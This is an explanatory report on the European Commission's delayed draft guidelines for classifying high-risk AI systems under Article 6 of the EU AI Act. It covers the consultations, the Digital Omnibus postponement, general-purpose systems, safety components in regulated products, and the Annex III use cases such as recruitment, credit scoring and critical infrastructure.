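# The European Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6 of the AI Act

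## What Article 6 requires and why the guidelines came late

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules begin to apply in stages. The Act treats AI systems according to the risk they pose, banning a few practices, such as social scoring, and leaving most systems almost untouched. The heaviest duties short of a ban fall on "high-risk" systems, and Article 6 sets the test for identifying them. The European Commission's public overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

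### High-risk status and the two routes into it

Companies may sell and use high-risk systems if they meet certain conditions. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. It must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. Before selling the system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check against these requirements that providers often carry out themselves. Deployers, the organisations that use a system in their professional work, have fewer duties.

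An AI system can be classified as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Medical devices are the standard example. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III across eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Under Article 6(3), a provider may treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, but the provider must document the assessment and register the system.

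Providers classify their own systems, and no authority approves the classification in advance. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out in *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that a wrong classification can lead to penalties from the national market surveillance authorities. Article 6(5) therefore required the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 6 in practice by 2 February 2026, after consulting the board on which the member states sit. The guidelines had to include a comprehensive list of examples of high-risk and non-high-risk systems.

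The guidelines are not binding. Addleshaw Goddard explains in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, but that market surveillance authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach. A provider may disagree with the guidelines, but the compliance vendor Secure Privacy says in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* that, in practice, a provider that departs from them needs a reasoned file justifying its decision, because the authorities will start from the Commission's reading.

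### The 2025 consultation

The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the AI Act, began work on the guidelines with a questionnaire. It was open from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and informed two sets of guidelines, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened a consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk*. The first was on classification. The second was to explain the requirements for high-risk systems and how duties are divided along the supply chain, from the maker of a component to the final user.

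The Commission called the consultation "targeted", but it was open to a wide range of respondents. AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025), the reply of a European finance industry association, contains a copy of the questionnaire, which lists providers and deployers of AI systems among the intended respondents and states that the categories are not limited to those listed. Other bodies described the consultation as public, including Malta's data protection authority in IDPC's *European Commission launches public consultation on high-risk AI systems* (2025), which relayed the Commission's request for practical examples and for issues that needed clarifying.

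*European Commission Consultation on High-Risk AI Systems* (2025), from the actuaries' association AAE, summarises the consultation questions. Respondents could comment on each of the two routes. The AI Office also asked them how to define terms such as "intended purpose" and "substantial modification", how to interpret "safety component", and how to split responsibilities between those who build AI and those who use it. Several of these terms determine whether a system is high-risk, and a year after the Act became law, the Commission was still asking industry how to define them.

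The Commission promised to publish a summary of the consultation results through the AI Office (Inside Global Tech, *The European Commission opens public consultation on high-risk AI systems*, 2025), but it does not appear to have released one, or a count of the replies. Some respondents posted their own submissions, but these are too few to show what most respondents thought. In one, the civil liberties organisation Liberties (2025) raised concerns about the boundary between high-risk and prohibited uses. Annex III lists some uses of biometric identification and emotion recognition as high-risk, while Article 5 prohibits others. Liberties wanted the guidelines to affirm that a high-risk classification does not weaken the prohibition.

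Some in industry were already asking for a pause in the Act's whole timetable. *European Commission launches public consultation on high-risk AI systems*, the law firm Hogan Lovells' announcement of the consultation to its clients, noted that "some voices" were making this request.

### The missed deadline

The Commission's earlier guidelines on the Act had also come late. The Act's prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025, but the Commission didn't publish the guidelines explaining them until 4 February. Guidelines on what counts as an AI system followed on 6 February. The legislators had planned to allow more time for the high-risk rules. Guidelines due on 2 February 2026 would have given companies six months before the rules for Annex III systems took effect on 2 August 2026.

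On 26 January 2026, a week before the deadline, Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general in the Commission's department for communications networks, signalled that the guidelines might be late. According to Barnes & Thornburg, she explained that the guidance needed to provide legal certainty. The Commission then missed the deadline without publishing even a draft. Duball, in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports "various delays" between February and the release in May.

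This explanation for the delay is thin. Careless guidelines would have done harm, since companies would have built compliance programmes around them. But without guidelines, providers who had to classify their systems by August had no certainty. The delay was bearable because the Commission had by then asked the legislators to move the August date.

### Standards and the Digital Omnibus on AI

The main reason for that request was a second delay, in harmonised standards. These are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows them, its system is presumed to comply with the Act. Without them, the provider has to work out for itself what, for example, "appropriate" accuracy means, and then defend its answer.

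The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, tracks the delays to the harmonised standards. In May 2023, the Commission asked the two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver them by April 2025. When the bodies missed that deadline, the Commission extended it in June 2025 to August 2025, and they missed that too. The first standard, on quality management systems for AI providers, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. If the high-risk rules had started in August 2026, as originally planned, no harmonised standard would have been in place.

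On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act Delay Explained* describes it as one of two linked packages proposed that day, the other dealing with data protection and related laws. The Commission proposed replacing the fixed start date for the high-risk rules with one that depended on its own decision confirming that adequate support for compliance, such as standards, common specifications or guidelines, was available. The rules would apply six months after that decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I systems. They would apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively at the latest, even without a decision.

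In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the trigger and kept only the backstop dates. The high-risk rules in Chapter III of the Act now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, sixteen months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems, a year later than planned.

The change gives companies a starting date they can plan around, but no assurance that the tools will exist by then. Under the proposal, they would have had some assurance of that, although they could not have known the date until the Commission acted. In the recitals, the explanatory part of the regulation, the legislators wrote that the Commission "should ensure" that supporting measures are in place in due time, but they attached no consequence if it fails to do so.

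The negotiations nearly ran out of time. Parliament adopted its first amendments on 26 March 2026, and the two sides expected a deal in late April. It slipped because they disagreed about Annex I, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Sources differ on the adoption date. The European Parliament timeline gives 29 May 2026, but according to the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council approved it on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, and it was published in the Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline would have taken effect.

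The new Article 113 postpones the high-risk sections "with the exception of Article 6(5)", which requires the Commission to issue the guidelines. The legislators gave companies more time to comply with the high-risk rules without giving the Commission more time to explain which systems those rules cover.

The rule for systems already on the market, Article 111(2), has changed. In the 2024 version, the high-risk rules applied to a high-risk system on the market before 2 August 2026 only if its design later changed significantly. The cut-off is now the date on which Chapter III begins to apply. On the natural reading, that is December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems.

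According to the recitals, the rule applies by type and model. Once a provider has lawfully placed one unit on the market, it may keep selling units of the same model without new certification as long as the design stays the same. A firm that launches a CV-ranking tool for private employers in November 2027 could therefore still be selling that version years later without meeting the high-risk requirements. A significant design change ends the protection, which may happen soon for software that its maker updates constantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The Act's bans apply regardless of when a system reached the market.

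### The case for and against postponement

The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by pointing out that the standards, the national authorities and the bodies that carry out conformity assessments were all late. In their view, keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs to an unjustified level. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, were relieved. From August, they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot.

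The evidence on standards supports this argument, but it is a weaker defence of the late guidelines. Standards describe how a high-risk system can meet the requirements, while the guidelines address the earlier question of whether a system is high-risk at all. The Commission could have answered that question before any standard was finished. The recitals also list the delayed availability of "alternative guidance" among the grounds for postponement. Guidance is largely the Commission's responsibility, so its own delay became part of the case for more time.

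Critics attack the delay from two directions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the Omnibus a missed opportunity, with changes "more cosmetic than real", because it gave Brussels more time but left the burden largely unchanged. Companies will still face most of the same requirements in 2027.

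Others object that postponement harms the people these systems assess. The European Commission itself argues on its overview page that existing law does not protect them sufficiently, since it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, and so to tell whether a job applicant or a benefits claimant was treated unfairly. If that is right, every month of postponement leaves people without sufficient protection for longer, and the revised Article 111 adds to the harm by letting more systems onto the market under the old conditions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 civil society groups were still pressing EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act.

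By the spring of 2026, some delay was hard to avoid because small providers would struggle to comply without harmonised standards, though it is possible to do so, and in many countries the supervisory authority was not ready. The sixteen-month postponement is harder to defend than a shorter one, and will be harder still to defend if the remaining standards are missing in late 2027. Raposo's complaint is about the content of the requirements, so a different date would not have resolved it.

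### The draft of May 2026

On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), three and a half months after the deadline and while the Omnibus was still going through its final votes. The draft is split into three files, on general principles, Annex I and Annex III, so that readers can go straight to the relevant use case. An online explorer presents the same material by area. The draft is meant to help market surveillance authorities, providers and deployers apply Article 6 in the same way. Its examples are meant to cover every area and use case, but the Commission warns that they are not exhaustive and that it may update them, which is more modest than the "comprehensive list" in Article 6(5).

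A second consultation opened the same day. The Commission asked businesses, public authorities, researchers and citizens whether the text was clear and the examples useful, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Feedback sought on EC guidelines for high-risk AI systems classification*. The Commission planned a summary report and would count only answers to the online questionnaire.

The Commission extended the consultation deadline by a month, from 23 June to 23 July 2026, though many accounts give only the original date. The law firm Osborne Clarke was already giving its clients the new date by 18 June, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) shows that the software industry group filed its answers on 15 July, three weeks after the original deadline.

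As of early December 2026, the Commission has not published the final guidelines, which were due in February. Secure Privacy reports that the Commission has said it will adopt them by the end of 2026. That date rests on a vendor's account, and the Commission has already missed one deadline for the guidelines.

The final guidelines will also have to account for the Omnibus, which the legislators signed seven weeks after the draft came out. It narrowed the definition of a safety component and added three paragraphs to Article 6. Parts of the draft, especially those on regulated products, need checking against the new wording.

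If the Commission finishes by the end of the year, providers of Annex III systems will have the final text about eleven months before the rules apply to them, compared with six months under the original timetable.

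## Intended purpose and AI in regulated products

Both routes into high-risk status depend first on whether the software is an AI system and what its provider intends it to do. Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission adds little to this definition in the draft, noting that some software, including some automated decision-making, falls outside it and referring readers to its 2025 guidelines on the subject. In its statement of 20 July 2026, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) asked the Commission to sort AI systems by how autonomous they are and let that affect their classification. Article 6 contains no such criterion, and the Commission can't add one through non-binding guidelines.

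Intended purpose determines the classification in far more cases. Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as the provider specifies it in the instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for predictable uses outside that purpose. A system's classification therefore depends largely on how its provider describes it. The Commission wants this description to be unambiguous and to cover all of the system's contexts of use.

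### General-purpose systems and paragraph 12

A general-purpose AI system, such as a chat assistant, can draft emails but also rank job applicants, which is an Annex III use. The European Commission says in paragraph 12 of the draft that such a system can count as high-risk even if its provider never mentioned recruitment. The Commission looks at the provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, marketing and technical documentation. If these present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission deems the intended purpose to include those uses. This applies "in particular" where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

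A provider cannot rely only on an exclusion in its terms of service. Suppose the terms forbid using an AI assistant for recruitment, but the provider's website shows a manager shortlisting candidates with it. The Commission would disregard the exclusion because the provider is promoting the use it claims to exclude. The Commission expects providers to describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all their materials.

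Business groups warned that the draft could put general-purpose AI in the high-risk category, as Borak reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (2026). The software industry group BSA (2026), in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach*, argues that no provider can technically rule out every foreseeable high-risk use of a system built for many purposes. BSA believes the Commission has turned a test of purpose into a "capability test" and wants the sentence on feasible and foreseeable uses removed. In its earlier reply to the consultation, BSA had asked for examples of contract terms and documentation that would be enough to limit high-risk uses "consistently", but the draft includes none.

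DIHK objects that companies will struggle to tell intended purpose from misuse if a foreseeable use can become part of the intended purpose by default. The Act uses "reasonably foreseeable" in its definition of misuse, which lies outside the intended purpose. DIHK asked for sample wording and a checklist.

The blogger abeldantas defends paragraph 12 in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* and accuses industry of attacking a straw man. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which such systems run, but abeldantas argues that these rules are not a "free pass", because today's models will carry out high-risk tasks if asked.

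The wording of paragraph 12 supports the main point of this defence. The Commission's conclusion depends on how the provider presents the system and whether it sets consistent limits. Capability alone does not make a system high-risk, and the Commission never requires the provider to block every high-risk use technically. The rule also makes practical sense, because without it a company could sell an assistant for "any business task", earn money from recruiters and leave them to meet requirements on training data they have never seen.

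The Commission's approach is weakest where a provider says nothing about a use. Article 3(12) refers to the use that the provider has specified, and a provider that doesn't mention recruitment has not specified it. The Commission handles such cases with a presumption that is not in the Act, and a court might reject it. For now, a provider that wants to stay out of the high-risk category would be wise to state in every document which uses it excludes, and to remove any marketing that contradicts those exclusions.

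### How others take on a provider's duties

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party can become subject to a provider's duties in three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

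BSA argues that any customer who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use changes its purpose and should be responsible for that change. DLA Piper (2026) also warns users that they may take on provider obligations if their use is high-risk. But the change-of-purpose rule covers only systems that were not already high-risk. If an assistant is already high-risk under paragraph 12, an employer that uses it to score applicants does not change its classification and remains a deployer, with lighter duties than a provider. If the original provider has consistently excluded recruitment, the employer becomes the provider. The dispute over paragraph 12 is therefore largely about whether the company that built the system or its many customers must do the compliance work.

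The digital rights group CDT Europe asked the Commission to specify when deployers who modify a system's purpose take on these responsibilities, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

The Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, rewrote Article 25(2). When a new provider takes over, the original one ceases to be the provider of that specific system but must still help the new one, where relevant by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. It can now be fined for failing to do so. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A clear exclusion therefore benefits the provider in a second way, provided its marketing is consistent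 with the exclusion.

### The product route and safety components

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that product requires a third-party conformity assessment. The Article 6(3) exemption does not apply to systems classified this way.

Annex I lists EU laws on goods such as machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and vehicles. The European Commission regards an AI system as a product in its own right if it reaches the market independently, has its own intended purpose and falls directly under one of the listed laws. Some machinery software meets these conditions. Consumer goods are not exempt, and AI supplied later as a software update or remote service can also be high-risk.

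The classification of AI inside a larger product depends on whether the AI is a safety component. Under Article 3(14), a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers them, whatever its purpose. The Commission applies this definition across all sectors, even where a product law defines "safety component" differently.

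A vision system that detects a person in a robot's work cell and stops the robot has a safety function. So does software that monitors a part for wear, if the part's failure could injure someone. Improving comfort, convenience or performance is not a safety function.

Paragraph 43 of the draft illustrates the dangerous-failure ground with a household gas appliance whose manufacturer uses AI to make combustion more efficient. Saving energy is not a safety function, so the AI's purpose does not make it a safety component. It is still one if the appliance's design means that a fault in the AI could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. An AI system that only schedules heating around the household's habits is not a safety component, because a fault would mean discomfort or a higher bill. The classification depends on the whole appliance, so if an independent shut-off reliably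 prevented the danger, the combustion AI would presumably not be a safety component.

The Commission applies the same reasoning to AI that times lift doors and to lane assistance, because a failure could injure a passenger or steer a car into a collision. AI that recommends music in a connected toy meets neither ground. Most AI in smart home appliances doesn't either, although AI in door locks and child-lock functions may. Failure includes wrong outputs, delays and gradual loss of performance. The danger must be more than theoretical, and purely financial loss does not count.

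Much of the industry feedback concerned the line between useful software and safety software. DIHK asked when predictive maintenance, which companies often buy to save money and plan work, becomes a safety function. BSA wanted the Commission to accept a statement in a contract or product documentation that a system has no safety function. Such a statement may be good evidence of purpose, but a system whose failure would be dangerous is still a safety component, whatever the provider intended.

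BSA also wanted to exclude systems whose outputs a person reviews and which cannot act directly on equipment. This is a stronger argument, since a human check can stop a wrong output from causing an injury, but only if the reviewer has the time and information to notice the mistake.

### Manufacturers that assess their own products

EU product law sets out a range of conformity assessment procedures, known as modules A to H. Under module A, which legislators intended for simple, low-risk goods, the manufacturer alone checks its product. Most of the other procedures involve a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to assess products. For certain products, the laws on toys, machinery and radio equipment allow module A only if the manufacturer applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant health and safety requirements.

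Under paragraphs 56 to 59 of the guidelines, a product assessed only under module A can meet the third-party condition in Article 6(1), and its AI can therefore be high-risk, if module A depends on harmonised standards. The European Commission looks at whether the law subjects the product to "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" before sale, through either a third party or "equivalent mechanisms", which include self-assessment with mandatory standards. A manufacturer's choice of how to demonstrate compliance does not change the classification of its AI. According to Osborne Clarke, many businesses had assumed that products assessed only under module A did not meet the third-party condition, and that their AI therefore could not be high-risk under Article 6(1).

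The wording of Article 6(1) does not easily fit the Commission's reading. The product must be "required to undergo" a third-party assessment, with no mention of equivalent mechanisms, and a manufacturer that may lawfully avoid the assessment is not, in the ordinary sense, required to have it. The Commission relies on recital 15 of the 2025 Toys Safety Regulation, in which the legislators wrote that opting out of third-party assessment should not affect a toy's high-risk classification. But a recital is not an operative rule, and this one is about toys. The Commission applies the same reasoning to machinery without citing a similar recital.

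But the opposite reading has odd results. If two companies sold identical toys containing AI, only the one that hired a notified body would have a high-risk system.

An AI system can be high-risk even when the manufacturer may assess the product itself. Article 43(3) supports this better than any argument in the draft. Since the Act's original 2024 version, a manufacturer that may assess its own product on the basis of harmonised standards can use that option only if it has also applied standards covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It can instead apply common specifications, which are technical rules adopted by the Commission. If self-assessment took the AI out of the high-risk category, the rule would never apply. In the Omnibus, EU legislators kept the rule and added that high-risk classification "does not affect the choice of the conformity assessment procedure".

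The Commission's conclusion is probably right for products whose manufacturers can avoid assessment by a notified body only by applying standards. Its reasoning does not extend to products whose manufacturers can use module A unconditionally.

The 2026 feedback contains less disagreement on this point than the stakes would suggest. BSA commented on safety components in detail but did not address paragraphs 56 to 59. DIHK did not contest the Commission's reading either, but complained that without enough harmonised standards, companies may have to pay for third-party assessments that the risk does not justify. Article 43(3) supports this complaint, since a manufacturer without suitable AI standards or common specifications loses the option to assess itself. Consumer groups do not appear to have published a position on these paragraphs.

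### Where the Omnibus overtakes the draft

The Commission told respondents that the draft took account of the coming changes to Article 6(1) and the definition of a safety component, but the draft only partly reflects the final law. In paragraph 32, the Commission quotes the old definition. The new one also explains "safety function", but in nearly the same words the Commission uses in paragraph 37, so the result should not change.

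Under the new Article 6(1a), AI used solely for non-safety aspects of, for example, user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component. Article 6(1b) overrides this exclusion if a failure "would endanger health and safety". The gas-combustion optimiser can therefore still qualify as a safety component, but two details of the draft need another look. In paragraph 38 the Commission asks whether a failure "could" endanger people or property, which is a lower threshold than "would". The legislators also left property out of Article 6(1b), though they kept it in the definition of a safety component, so it is unclear whether an optimiser whose failure could damage only property still qualifies.

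Article 6(1c) supersedes paragraph 25. A product no longer meets the third-party condition if it needs third-party assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals. The Commission had reached a similar result through the definition of a safety component, but it still counted fundamental rights as a relevant interest. Under the new rule, an assessment required only to protect privacy would not meet the condition.

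The biggest change is that European Union legislators moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. For products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, and compliance is part of the product's usual conformity assessment. For products in Section B, which include cars and aircraft, Article 6(1) still determines which AI is high-risk, but most of the Act does not apply to that AI, and the requirements are to come through each sector's own laws. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In principle, manufacturers will then not need separate conformity assessments for the safety component under the AI Act and for the complete machine, as the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

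The robot-cell vision system can therefore still be high-risk, but most of its manufacturer's duties will come from machinery law. The machinery passage in paragraph 59 needs the same qualification. Paragraph 60, on the difference between the two sections, is also out of date. It lists only Articles 6(1), 102 to 109 and 112 as applying to Section B products, but the amended Article 2(2) also includes Articles 110 and 111 and a new Article 60a on real-world testing.

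Some AI Act requirements may also be limited for Section A products where existing product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. If it adopts the final guidelines by the end of 2026, a lift manufacturer could know that its AI is high-risk months before it knows which requirements apply in full.

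## The Annex III use cases and the draft's examples

The eight areas in Annex III are broad, but Article 6(2) covers only the specific uses listed under each. A school that plans its bus routes with AI is working in education, but route planning is not among the four education use cases, so Article 6(2) does not apply. The European Commission treats the list as exhaustive, so neither a supervisory authority nor the guidelines can add to it.

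For most use cases, the Commission gives examples of systems that are high-risk, systems that fall outside the use case, and systems that fall within it but are exempt under Article 6(3). The table pairs a high-risk example from each area with one outside the use case.

| Area in Annex III | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Biometrics | Matching stadium camera images against a biometric database after an incident, to identify offenders | Unlocking a smartphone with the owner's face |
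| 2. Critical infrastructure | Controlling the fire alarm in a cloud computing centre | Forecasting energy demand to optimise the electricity grid |
| 3. Education and training | Evaluating applications and test scores to decide who is eligible for admission | A university chatbot that explains the admission requirements |
| 4. Employment | Scoring and ranking job applicants for recruiters | Suggesting changes to a CV, for the candidate's eyes only |
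| 5. Essential services and benefits | Recommending whether to grant a person unemployment benefit | Working out which office should handle a benefit application |
| 6. Law enforcement | Estimating a person's risk of becoming a victim of domestic violence | Predicting where road accidents are likely |
| 7. Migration, asylum and borders | Detecting people approaching a land border and alerting patrols | Estimating crowd size at a crossing to shorten queues |
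| 8. Justice and democratic processes | Drafting a court's judgment from the facts and case law | Searching case law by keyword |

### Rules that apply across the areas

Under paragraph 70 of the draft, having a person make the final decision does not affect whether a system falls within Annex III, because human review does not change what the system is for. This also applies to the many products that vendors describe as decision support. The European Commission gives the example of software that flags sickness-benefit claims for possible fraud. A case handler investigates each flagged claim, but the system is still high-risk because the flag determines whose claim faces delay or refusal.

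Human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. Addleshaw Goddard point out that it is a requirement for high-risk systems, so if it also took them out of the category, a provider could avoid all the other requirements by meeting that one. Human involvement can still help a provider show that its system performs a minor enough task for the Article 6(3) exemption.

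Several use cases apply only if the system evaluates "natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies or other legal entities. They still apply if the system evaluates both. The Commission counts sole traders, freelancers and other self-employed people as natural persons even when they act in the course of business.

Some public-sector use cases also extend to private firms that act "on behalf of" an authority. A firm does so if the authority delegates an activity to it or asks for its support in specific cases, but not if the firm acts voluntarily or to meet its own legal duties. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its duty under EU law to detect money laundering is therefore acting for itself, and its system is not a law enforcement system. The same software could be high-risk if used by a contractor working for the police, so a vendor that sells to both has to decide which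 use it intends.

Classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful. The Commission confirms that if a system meets the conditions of both a prohibition and a high-risk use case, the prohibition prevails. Liberties had asked for this assurance in 2025.

### Recruitment and the management of workers

Point 4(a) covers AI for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission asks whether the system affects a person's chances of getting the work. Software that sorts applicants into "high fit" and "low fit" is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because the output only has to influence the decision appreciably. The law firm Cuatrecasas calls this a broad functional interpretation. The Commission justifies this interpretation by the imbalance of power between employers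 and applicants and the effect of hiring decisions on people's livelihoods.

On this reading, recruitment begins before anyone applies. An algorithm that chooses which social media users see a vacancy is high-risk because it determines who hears about the job. Placing the advertisement on a nursing website, where every visitor can see it, is not high-risk, and neither is general advertising that presents the company as a good employer without mentioning a vacancy.

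An AI system that a jobseeker uses to rank vacancies falls outside point 4(a) if only she sees the results. But an employment agency's system that suggests vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk. A commercial job site that recommends openings to its users resembles both, and none of the draft's examples settles how to classify it.

The Commission reads area 4 most broadly in its example of online platforms where consumers look for a self-employed person to do a job. It considers an AI system high-risk if it ranks these workers, since the ranking affects their future work. The title of area 4 includes "access to self-employment", which supports protecting freelancers, but a householder choosing a plumber is not recruiting in any ordinary sense. If the final guidelines keep this example, the ranking systems of many service marketplaces will be high-risk.

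Point 4(b) applies once people are working. It covers decisions on terms of work, promotion and termination; task allocation based on behaviour or personal traits; and performance monitoring and evaluation. A scheduling system is high-risk if it gives the best shifts to workers who are punctual and rarely refuse an offer, but not if it uses only availability, distance and whether the worker has a forklift permit.

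"Termination" includes more than formal dismissal. In one example, a tutoring platform's system suspends tutors for a month if their score stays below four out of five for three weeks, and later deactivates their accounts if their ratings do not recover. The Commission treats this as ending the work relationship. Routine matters such as desk allocation are too minor to count as decisions on the terms of work.

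Point 4(b) of Annex III refers to systems that "monitor and evaluate" workers, but the Commission reads "and" as "or". A system that monitors performance without evaluating it can therefore be high-risk. The wording leaves this reading open to challenge, although a literal reading would let an employer avoid point 4(b) by using software to monitor workers and leaving the evaluation to managers. The Commission narrows its reading by excluding tools that warn only the worker about a possible mistake, as long as they are not designed to pressure workers to produce more. It also excludes systems used purely for safety or to meet external legal duties such as logging financial transactions.

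BSA's objection to paragraph 12 matters particularly here, because a broader definition of recruitment means the provider of a general-purpose assistant has to exclude more uses.

### Creditworthiness

Point 5(b) covers AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons or establishes their credit score, except AI used to detect financial fraud. A poor score can stop someone from getting a mortgage, a flat or a phone contract. A credit agency's scoring system is covered even if other companies make the decisions based on its scores.

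The European Commission limits the use case in point 5(b) to "essential" services, such as bank accounts, ordinary loans and mortgages. This excludes premium credit cards, travel loans and borrowing to trade securities. The word "essential" comes from the title of area 5 and a recital, not from point 5(b) itself. Fewer lenders benefit from the limit because a system used for both mortgages and travel loans is still high-risk, and the provider must show that its system is intended solely for non-essential services.

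The treatment of pricing is harder to defend. A system that combines credit scoring and pricing is high-risk under point 5(b), but a separate system that sets interest rates is not, even if it uses a credit score. If a lender splits the two functions, the high-risk requirements apply only to the scoring system, even though an unaffordable rate has much the same effect on a borrower as a refusal.

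The exception applies only under point 5(b), and only to systems whose main purpose is fraud detection. A bank's tool for spotting forged income statements is not high-risk, but a public authority's tool for flagging suspicious benefit claims is, because the Act contains no fraud exception in the use case on public benefits.

The least convincing credit examples are in paragraphs 73 and 74. The Commission states that sole traders are natural persons in their commercial activity. It then concludes that a system scoring the owner of a small business with no separate legal personality does not evaluate a natural person if it "uses only business or company data".

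Suppose a self-employed electrician applies for a loan to buy a van, and the bank's system scores her on turnover and unpaid invoices. She and the business are legally the same person, so both the loan and the score are hers. The bank is therefore evaluating a natural person under the general rule, but not under the example, because of the type of data it used. Point 5(b) does not make the classification depend on the data, and the Commission's explanation of creditworthiness includes income and payment behaviour, which for a sole trader are largely business data.

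Under paragraph 74, a system that assesses companies with separate legal personality from their balance sheets is outside point 5(b), so long as it is not intended to evaluate anyone's personal finances. This follows from the wording of point 5(b). The Commission also excludes the assessment of an owner who backs the company's loan, "even though they are acting as a natural person", because the company is the main beneficiary. But point 5(b) depends on whose creditworthiness the system evaluates, and here it is the owner's.

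A better argument for both exclusions is that a business loan is not an essential private service. That would be consistent with the Commission's treatment of travel loans, but would need some defence in the case of the electrician, whose livelihood may depend on the van. The final guidelines should either make that argument or drop both exclusions. Until then, a lender that scores sole traders would be safer treating its system as high-risk.

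### Critical infrastructure

Point 2 covers AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission sets two conditions. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure to prevent or limit injury to people or damage to property. A member state must also have identified the operator as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on protecting essential services.

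The first condition excludes software that only informs, organises or optimises, and systems used solely for cybersecurity. It is narrower than the general definition of a safety component, which also covers components whose failure would be dangerous. In one example, an error in an AI forecast of grid imbalances could affect the grid's stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but the Commission places the system outside the use case because it has no direct link to the potential harm.

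The examples are inconsistent. In paragraph 184 the Commission lists detecting worn parts that need maintenance as a safety function if neglecting the work could directly endanger the infrastructure and people. Yet it classifies predictive maintenance for roads and gas pipelines as not high-risk. DIHK's question about when predictive maintenance becomes a safety function therefore applies here too. Paragraph 186 probably answers it, because there the Commission considers backup systems that could prevent the harm. On that reading, maintenance software is a safety component only if no other safeguard would catch the fault in time.

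That explanation does not work for electricity grids. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on matters such as grid stability or shutdown, but not if it flags the anomalies for an operator to check, because it then only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". In both cases, the system informs a person who then decides. The Commission also excludes a tool that warns the control centre of an impending outage, but classifies a real-time translation tool for transport staff as high-risk because clear communication contributes to safety.

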